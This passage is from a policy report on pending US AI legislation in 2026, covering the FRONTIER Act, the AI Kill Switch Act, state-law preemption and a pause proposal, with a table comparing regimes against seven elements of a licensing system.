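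Republicans have backed all four bills, so there may be enough votes to pass something. Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the bill. Her new version would add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors. Ted Lieu, the main sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, became the fourth-ranking House Democrat in November and wants his bill passed before the outgoing Congress ends, Broadband Breakfast reported. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

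The sponsors disagree more about state law than about emergency powers. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have displaced state rules for three years, possibly including three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban on state rules to new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the ban's targets. Trahan's November version would let stricter state laws survive, though she has not published the text. Broadband Breakfast reports that a technology trade group is still pressing for a single set of national rules. If a federal law preempted state laws without giving the federal government a working power to stop a model, developers would have fewer obligations than they have now.

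Some members of Congress want to go further than licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No developer could satisfy that condition by making its model safer, because only Congress can create the agency. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the intelligence committee, proposes that NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, will sit in the new House.

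### How the regimes compare with a license

The table scores each regime against the seven elements of a working license. "Yes" means the rule provides for the element, whether or not anyone has the staff to carry it out. A dash means there is no decision to appeal. Press accounts of the American AI Security Act and Anthropic's draft leave some points open. The US review has two rows because the June letter to Anthropic was compulsory and the August framework is voluntary.

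| Regime | Defined scope | Permission first | Published standard | Examiner | Conditions | Power to halt or withdraw | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, in force | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China's filing rules, in force | Yes, public services | Yes, in practice | Yes, mostly on content | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly, under general law |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes | No | No | Partly, auditors | No | No | — |
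| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Partly, must join the tests | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly, in emergencies | Yes, in emergencies | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | Partly | Partly, after an incident | Partly, after an incident | Yes, after an incident | Yes |
| American AI Security Act | Partly, left to Commerce | Yes, unless the deadline passes | Not known | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not known |
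| Anthropic's draft | Not known | No | Partly | Yes | Not known | Yes, through a judge | Yes |
| June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Partly, two named models | Yes, for foreign access | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| August 2026 framework | No, details withheld | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | — |
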